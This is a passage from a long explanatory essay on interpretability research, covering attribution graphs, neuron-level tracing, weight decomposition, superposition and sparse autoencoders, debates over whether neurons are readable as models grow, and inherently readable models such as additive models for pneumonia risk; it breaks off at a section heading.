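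1. Researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's blocks of neurons using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They substitute these features for the neurons, which gives a "replacement model".
3. For the prompt they are studying, they hold the attention fixed at the values it had in the original model. They also add correction terms, called error nodes, wherever the features fall short. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
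4. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. If a feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of weight 2, it contributes 6.
5. They discard the features that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of them, and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. They label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
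7. They suppress or boost these groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In one example the prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Claude answered "Austin". The model might have worked this out in two steps or memorised it. The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there, together with features for "capital", to features that make the model output "Austin". It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

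Lindsey and colleagues then tested the two-step path. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas step is real, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

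### What the replacement model leaves out

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published examples are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Much of the shortfall comes from the replacement model. The researchers tested an 18-layer model on prompts that it got right without being very sure. Before they added error nodes, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on only half of these prompts. Features accounted for 80% of what went into the graphs on a lenient measure that gives partial credit, and 61% on a stricter one. Error nodes, which nobody can interpret, made up the rest. When someone changes an activation, the replacement's response is close to the original's one layer later, but the discrepancies grow from layer to layer.

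Because attention is held fixed, a graph includes the information that attention carried but not why the model attended where it did. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part, that the model attended there because "Sally" had followed "Aunt". Earlier researchers had already explained this mechanism in much smaller models. Graphs of multiple-choice questions have the same gap, so they omit the step that Lieberum and colleagues spent most of their effort on.

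Graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they can miss the cause when a model gives an answer because something switched off its features for "can't answer". When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. This is a serious weakness for finding defects, because the transcoder imitates the model worst on unusual inputs, which testers are least likely to have tried.

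### Tracing without a replacement

One way to avoid these errors is to trace circuits through the model's original neurons instead of a replacement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They tested how the model matches verbs to subjects, as in "the secretaries near the cars *have*". About 200 neurons accounted for almost all of this behaviour. When the researchers set the other neurons to their average values, the model still chose the right verb form. When they did the same to the 200, its preference for that form nearly disappeared.

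Arora and colleagues also reproduced the two-step reasoning from city to state to capital, and could change the answer by adjusting small groups of neurons. Their method needs no second network, which saves a lot of computation. But it treats attention as fixed when scoring neurons, and the verb test used sentences from four simple templates. Whether people can make sense of single neurons in general is a separate dispute.

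Anthropic has taken a less detailed approach to a newer and more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the work for general readers. The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into a list of words. For each layer, researchers measure how a small change in the activations affects the words the model later produces, averaged over a thousand prompts. This shows which words a given activation makes more likely. While Claude counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

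The lens shows intermediate steps but doesn't trace how the model gets from one to the next. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it misses any concept that takes more than one word fragment to write. The study describes it as approximate and incomplete.

### Taking the weights apart

Attribution graphs describe a model's activations on one prompt. Understanding the weights, which are the same for every prompt, would be more useful for predicting what the model will do on other prompts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. Each piece responds to one pattern in the activations by producing one pattern as output. The researchers look for a split in which only a few pieces matter for any given input.

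In this method, a piece counts as unneeded only if removing it makes no difference, whichever other unneeded pieces are removed with it. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would dismiss them, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the training procedure searches for the ones that change the output most.

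Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They got about 10,000 working pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each fragment of text. The pieces often span several attention heads, so the method can describe how the model computes where to attend, which attribution graphs leave out. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand, and this changed how the model predicts emotions in the way they expected.

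But the pieces don't yet fully explain even this small model. When the researchers removed the unneeded pieces, the model performed only as well as it had after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on the method of removal. When they searched longer for damaging combinations of removals, the model's output bore almost no relation to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue, however, that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack.

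Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the idea to larger models by tying each piece of the weights to a feature in the activations. They tested whether the pieces were readable by asking a language model to pick out the one text in five that doesn't activate a given piece. For a weight matrix (one table of weights) in Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, their method scored 62%, while the method of Bushnaq and colleagues scored 20%, the same as guessing. The new method also rediscovered several parts of the GPT-2 name circuit without any information about it, which is good evidence that those parts are real.

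The largest model Cao and colleagues worked on was Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. In their main tests, they decomposed one of its roughly 250 weight matrices. Nobody has yet shown that the pieces from all the matrices of such a model would together reproduce its behaviour.

### The cost of each explanation

The number of authors is only a rough guide to the work involved, but few papers count the hours.

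| Study | Weights in the model | Behaviour | What the explanation covers | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 226,000 | Adding with remainders | 95% of the variation in output scores | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 117 million | Choosing a name | 26 heads, with known gaps | 5 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 70 billion | Choosing a letter | 80% of positive direct contributions | 7 |
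| Lindsey and colleagues | Not published | Next word of a short prompt | Satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts | 27 |
| Arora and colleagues | 8 billion | Matching verbs to subjects | Nearly all, on four templates | 4 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million | All of its text | Equal to 8–27% of its training | 8 |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't show how fast understanding declines with size. The 95% covers everything the adding network does, while the 80% covers the last step of one of the thousands of tasks Chinchilla can perform. Researchers have found the important components for narrow tasks in models of every size discussed here, but the tasks they can explain have hardly become more complicated, since matching a verb to its subject is no harder than choosing between John and Mary.

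The human effort also depends on the length of the text. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding a circuit took a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. If that means three hours for 50 words, and the work grows only in proportion to length, a model's written reasoning of 5,000 words would take 300 hours, and the resulting graph would explain a single word of the answer.

Language models can do some of this work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automated the slow work of labelling and grouping features, and got useful results on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. The study covered only one model. Its method also groups features without using information about how they influence one another, so someone still has to check that the groups match the steps the network carries out.

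## Whether the parts of large models can be read, and how size changes the answer

Researchers who trace a behaviour through a model need parts they can name. Neurons are the obvious candidates, because a model's makers can list every neuron and read its activation directly. If each neuron stood for one thing, describing a large model would be long but ordinary work. For several years most researchers in the field believed that neurons didn't each stand for one thing. In late 2026 several groups argued that this belief was mistaken, and others have disputed their arguments.

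### Neurons with several jobs

InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. When this neuron is highly active, an engineer can't tell whether the picture shows a cat or a car without looking at other neurons, which may also be polysemantic.

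Language models seemed harder to interpret. In 2023 a project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both figures as history. They help explain why much of the field gave up on reading neurons directly.

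### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in a single neuron, from superposition, which is a claim about how a whole set of activations stores information.

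Imagine a network that has only two neurons to record which of five topics a text is about. It could ignore three of the topics. Or it could give each topic its own pair of activations, spaced evenly around a circle like the corners of a pentagon:

| Topic | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Chess | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Latin | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Tax | −0.81 | −0.59 |
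| Cats | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a topic, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that topic's pair and adds the products. For a text about chess, the check for chess gives 0.31 × 0.31 + 0.95 × 0.95, or about 1. The checks for rain and Latin give 0.31, and those for tax and cats give −0.81. If the layer then subtracts 0.4 and replaces negative results with zero, only the result for chess stays above zero. Two neurons can therefore distinguish five topics, but anyone who studied the first neuron alone would find that its activation rises for rain, chess and cats and falls for Latin and tax.

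The drawback is that topics interfere with each other when they occur together. A text about both rain and Latin produces the activations 0.19 and 0.59. The check for chess gives 0.62, while the checks for rain and Latin give only 0.19 each, so after the subtraction the network wrongly registers only chess. How much this matters depends on how often topics coincide. If topics occur independently, rain and Latin coincide in one text in 10,000 when each turns up in one text in 100, and in a quarter of texts when each turns up in half of them.

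*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found the same trade-off in tiny networks trained to store five features in two numbers. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a larger version, in which a network had to remember 400 features with 30 neurons. These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but not how much of it there is in a language model.

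### Separating features with a second network

If neurons overlap in this way, researchers have to separate the features before they can read anything. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which works on one layer at a time:

1. It takes the layer's activations, say 1,000 numbers.
2. From these it computes a strength for each of a much larger set of features, perhaps 30,000. Most of the strengths should be zero.
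3. Each feature has a fixed pattern of 1,000 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies every pattern by its strength and adds them up, which should give back the original activations.

Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this total as small as possible:

squared error of the rebuilt activations + *λ* × sum of the strengths

The second term penalises using more features than necessary, and *λ* sets how strongly. In the pentagon example, an autoencoder could rebuild the activations for chess as 1 × chess, or as 1.62 × rain + 1.62 × Latin. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 3.24 in the second, so training favours the first.

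The same penalty makes the autoencoder inaccurate. If *λ* is 0.2, the loss from using chess at strength *s* is (1 − *s*)² + 0.2*s*, which is lowest when *s* is 0.9. The autoencoder therefore understates the feature by a tenth and rebuilds the activations as 0.28 and 0.86 instead of 0.31 and 0.95. Newer designs reduce this error, but an autoencoder can still miss features that it has no room for or that were too rare in its training texts.

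To test how much these errors matter, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and measure how much worse it predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. That estimate was for an autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the rise in loss, the model's error in predicting the next fragment of text, without explaining what it meant. The same rise is worse when the loss starts lower, so going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. The estimate is a two-year-old extrapolation, but attribution graphs, which use a related kind of network, still need error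 nodes to make up the difference.

There are other reasons for doubt. Autoencoders can produce plausible features for networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, and simpler tools have beaten them at some practical tasks. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions the assumption behind autoencoders that each concept has its own direction in the activations and that moving further in that direction means more of the concept. Hewitt trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, that steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, added together, steered it towards an unrelated one.

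If the meaning of a direction can depend on its strength, a dictionary with one label per direction will sometimes be wrong. But Hewitt trained these vectors to change meaning with strength, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model's own features do.

### The case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its most famous evidence. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. In another well-known example, a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car in a combination of neurons for later layers to read out. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads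 that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The best evidence in the essay is an experiment on InceptionV1, a network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements that other engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. The size and training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the retrained layer should have been hard to interpret too. The result concerns a small image network, though, and language models may have to store far more unrelated things.

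For language models, Cammarata gives a rough estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. A neuron in this kind of model multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. The product can be positive or negative, and Cammarata examines these two sides, or poles, separately. The estimate is that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood.

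Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

The 90% figure depends on several choices, as Cammarata says. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so how many functions it has depends on the weakest activation the auditor counts. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure, because a neuron with two unrelated functions, one on each pole, counts as two successes. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects new models, better tools and a different way of counting, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

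### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. Each layer of such a model has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each fragment of text to a few of them. For each fragment, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

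This means most expert neurons hardly matter for any particular fragment, but it doesn't show that anyone can read the ones that do. So Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activated a given neuron and which later ones used its output, and sorted its uses into groups they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

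AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- Another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model estimated the neuron's activation word by word from the description. Putting these estimates in place of a removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitute could repair at all, in passages where the neuron fires strongly.
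- A model used the description to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion fragments.

The last result is the most impressive, because a vague description would be little help in writing such a text. The first test is easier than it sounds, because the description "Colorado" will rule out most random passages even if the neuron responds to mountains in general. Only a passage about mountains elsewhere, such as the Alps, would expose the mistake. Tigges and colleagues also found that descriptions were less precise for weak activations, and they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

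Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view during a fellowship at Anthropic. They judged neurons by their effect on the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 8B fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention the name.

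In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a rate per case, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons only ever contribute one concept. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally stood for things related to the fact, so a fact can be readable even when it is spread across many neurons.

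Autoencoders were also supposed to describe what a model is doing with fewer active parts. Arora and colleagues found that ordinary neurons do this equally well, which removes one reason to train a second network.

### Objections from other researchers

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who put people's understanding of top models below 0.01%, said the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

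All three were responding to the October essay, so their remarks don't address the experiments published in November. Hilton could still be right about top models even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because listing what each neuron does doesn't explain how neurons work together. Cammarata agrees that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and says that some readers have taken the claims too far.

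Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. That interest makes the similar results from researchers outside Goodfire more valuable.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists several tests that researchers use to decide whether a part has a single meaning, such as whether it fires on a coherent set of inputs or plays a single causal role. The "John" neuron fails the first test and passes the second. The right test depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if they delete the neuron should care about its causal role, while someone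 who wants to use it to detect password cracking should care about which inputs make it fire.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the results also depend on the texts researchers run through the model, and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This gap is serious for anyone looking for defects, because an average over ordinary text reveals little about rare behaviour. Suppose that removing the weak activations left 999 fragments in 1,000 unaffected and made the loss on the other one 30 times as large. If the fragments had started with equal losses, the average would rise by 2.9%, the same figure that Tigges and colleagues reported.

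Not every network has readable neurons, either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the neurons of AlexNet, an older image network, gave a less complete account of the network and were harder for people to interpret than its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's old architecture, but future architectures may not be as readable as today's.

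### Readable parts with confusing connections

Superposition may still exist outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it in a transformer's running total, to which each layer adds its output. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, but its running total has only 4,096 numbers for each fragment of text, so the need for compression is much greater there. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. As further evidence against superposition in the neurons, Linsefors cites Bushnaq and colleagues' method for splitting weights into pieces, which found fewer working pieces in the blocks of neurons than there were neurons.

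A crowded running total would make the connections between neurons hard to read, even if every neuron had a clear label. In the pentagon example, anything that signals rain also changes the check for cats by 0.31. An engineer reading the weights would see a link between rain and cats that exists only because the two topics have to share space.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) use the term "interference weights" for links between readable parts that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their colleagues at Anthropic had noticed that many links in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of fragments of text, because the two features each link joined were never active together, and suspected interference. To study such links, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model and measured how much each link affects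 the output and whether it helps. Unlike Shone and Dunlap, they describe neurons as polysemantic, so researchers disagree about this even within Anthropic. If they are right about the weights, researchers who have labelled a model's parts must still find out which connections the model uses.

### Readability of one part

The claim that larger models are harder to explain could mean that each part is harder to read, that more parts contribute to each answer, or that describing the whole model takes more work. One of these can be true without the others.

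Individual parts seem to stay about equally readable as models grow. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 spanning a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. Cammarata reports similar results for language models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, but has not yet published the details.

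*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) is an older but more systematic study of language models. It trained probes to detect a feature, such as whether a text is in French, from a limited number of neurons. If a probe does well with only one neuron, the model probably has a neuron for that feature. The study covered more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Early layers tended to spread features over combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature.

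On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into narrower features, and others showed no clear pattern. The researchers chose the features in advance, so the study doesn't show how readable the rest of each model was.

The experiment by Heap and colleagues suggests the opposite, since descriptions of autoencoder features distinguished trained networks from random ones better in the smallest models. This may reflect a flaw in the autoencoders or the scoring. Running the tests of Tigges and colleagues on language models of increasing size would be a better way to find out, but nobody has done this.

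### Number of parts in one answer

The number of neurons a model uses for each fragment of text seems to rise with the model's size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post from November, a small group called inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's removal test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

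In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same happened in the other families without separate experts:

| Family | Weights in smallest and largest model | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per fragment | Growth in neurons needed |
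|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 600 million, 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In all four model families, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of weights. Size doesn't reliably predict the number of neurons across families, since the Granite model with 2 billion weights needed more than the OLMo model with 7 billion.

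The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8% omits the neurons in the model's shared expert, which is always on and was not part of the removal test. With those neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together and removed the weakest, the model needed 12% of them.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert almost nothing but legal text, the expert's neurons will seem to specialise in law because they rarely receive anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same fragments with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet repeated this test on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on the word being processed, so the result may differ.

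This is the group's first post on the forum, and other researchers have yet to check the trend. Using the same percentage for every model is also a problem, because larger models have lower losses, which makes 2.9% a smaller absolute rise for them. A small model with a loss of 3 may get worse by 0.087, while a large one with a loss of 2 may get worse by only 0.058. This stricter standard for large models could account for some of the extra neurons. But Bushnaq's point about loss implies that a given absolute rise does more harm to a better model, so a fixed absolute limit wouldn't be a fair comparison either.

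An engineer doesn't need to read 286,000 neurons to explain one choice. That many are needed to preserve nearly everything about the model's predictions, including the probabilities it assigns to thousands of other words. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to account for how Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject, though their test was less strict because it didn't set the other neurons to zero. The number needed to explain a single behavior matters more to someone repairing a particular fault, but nobody has measured how it changes with the size of the model.

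### Effort to describe the whole

A company that wants to rule out defects needs to know about all the neurons, including those that ordinary text seldom activates. According to figures from inneratom-ai, the smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons and the largest about 1.3 million. Describing each of a neuron's two poles in 20 words would take 1.5 million words for the small model and 53 million for the large one. Agents can write these descriptions, and a program can search them for words such as "poison".

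The number of connections grows much faster than the number of neurons. The small model has about 680 million pairs of neurons and the large one about 890 billion, 1,300 times as many. Most pairs probably don't interact usefully, but the weights alone don't reliably show which ones do, especially if Turner and colleagues are right about interference.

The description could still grow slowly if the neurons fall into groups. When one neuron for cars splits into 50 neurons for particular car models, a reader who understands the general idea has little more to learn. If the new neurons instead store unrelated facts or tricks, each needs its own entry in the description, and the compression argument is stronger. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found both features that split and features that gained a neuron of their own, but it didn't measure how many of a model's extra neurons belong to each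 kind.

Even if single neurons stay equally readable, the number that nobody understands will grow as models get larger. Suppose nobody understands 3% of the neurons needed for each fragment, in line with Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B. That would be about 420 neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 8,600 in the largest. Most of them may be harmless, but someone looking for a defect can't assume so without examining them.

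## Models built to be readable

Engineers usually train a language model to perform well and try to interpret it afterwards. Some researchers object that opacity is a choice, because engineers could instead restrict a model to a form people can follow and train it within those limits. The evidence for their view is strong for tabular data, such as hospital records, but much weaker for language.

### Asthma and pneumonia

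*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

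Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death matched the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home, without the care that had lowered their death rate.

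Accuracy scores could not reveal this defect. Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients die without intensive care and 5% die with it. If all the asthmatic patients in the records received intensive care, a model that predicts a 5% risk is right about them, including those set aside for testing. The prediction becomes wrong only when a hospital acts on it by withholding intensive care, which raises the risk to 20%.

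The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma fault, but they rejected the neural networks because they were worried about similar faults that nobody had noticed. For example, the networks might have learned the same kind of pattern about pregnant women, who might also have received extra care. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but a person could correct it by changing one weight.

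The case is good evidence against the claim that defects show only in measured outcomes, since a readable rule exposed a defect that the outcomes hid. The evidence about the neural networks is indirect, though. Nobody found the asthma pattern inside them. Caruana and colleagues infer from its presence in the rules that the networks had learned it too.

### Adding up curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. They used a generalised additive model, which gives every input its own curve and adds up the results:

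score = baseline + *f*<sub>1</sub>(age) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(temperature) + *f*<sub>3</sub>(asthma) + …

Training sets the shape of each curve. In a linear model every curve has to be a straight line, but here the risk can stay flat until the age of 50, rise slowly, and then rise fast from 66 to 90. A standard formula turns the score into a probability:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−score</sup>)

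In this example, an 86-year-old patient has asthma and a very high fever, and the patient's other terms add up to zero. The asthma score below is made up, but the other scores are close to those in the published model.

| Term | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Total | −1.15 |

A score of −1.15 means a 24% risk of death. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the score rises to −0.85 and the risk to 30%. If the doctor instead sets the term to +0.30, the score rises to −0.55 and the risk to 37%. Because the model only adds its terms together, the doctor can change one without altering the other curves, which nobody can do as cleanly in a typical neural network.

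Some inputs matter in combination, so Caruana and colleagues added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One of these terms shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients. The finished model had 56 terms, each of which a doctor could view as a graph or a coloured map. It contained the asthma pattern again, and it also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk. The 1990s project had missed these two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

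The model was also accurate. The usual measure for such predictions is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues ran the same comparison on a second problem, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Easy to read? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
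|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Mostly | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests (many trees combined) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (many trees in sequence) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The 1990s neural networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these pneumonia records, which puts them roughly level with the additive model with pairs. On another of the project's datasets, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Choosing logistic regression could therefore mean much worse performance, but this was partly because it fits straight lines, which a readable model doesn't have to do.

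### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to the common practice of building a second model to explain an opaque one. The second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If it is right 90% of the time, a defendant or a patient can't tell whether their own explanation is in the other 10%. A readable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

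The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth where the data are a table with meaningful columns. One example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. On data from one Florida county, three rules did about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for:

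- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

However, COMPAS is weak evidence about learned models. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it, so its opacity comes from secrecy. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is a better test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable additive model, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize.

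Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect such results. When data is limited, many different models fit it about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a model simple enough to read.

This makes a readable model likely for many problems but doesn't guarantee one. If the right answers follow no short rule, as with the book of coin tosses, every accurate model will be long. Rudin's argument is strongest where the outcome is noisy, as with re-arrest, because no model can predict it much better than a few rough rules can.

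A readable model may also be hard to find. Rudin's method looks for the rules that minimise

share of cases wrong + *λ* × number of rules

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard in general, but the program that found the three rules took less than a minute on the Florida data.

Rudin considers a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task. The milder law seems easier to defend, because it would show buyers how much accuracy they would give up with a readable model and let them decide. Some buyers accept lower accuracy. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes an insurance company that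 chose a set of rules over a more accurate neural network when IBM offered it both.

Zachary Lipton takes the other side in the same article. He suggests that researchers with enormous datasets could "place faith in empirical success", because requiring models to be readable might keep them from using more information than a person can consciously consider. The pneumonia case is awkward for this position, because the neural networks succeeded on every test the project had.

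### Why images and text are harder

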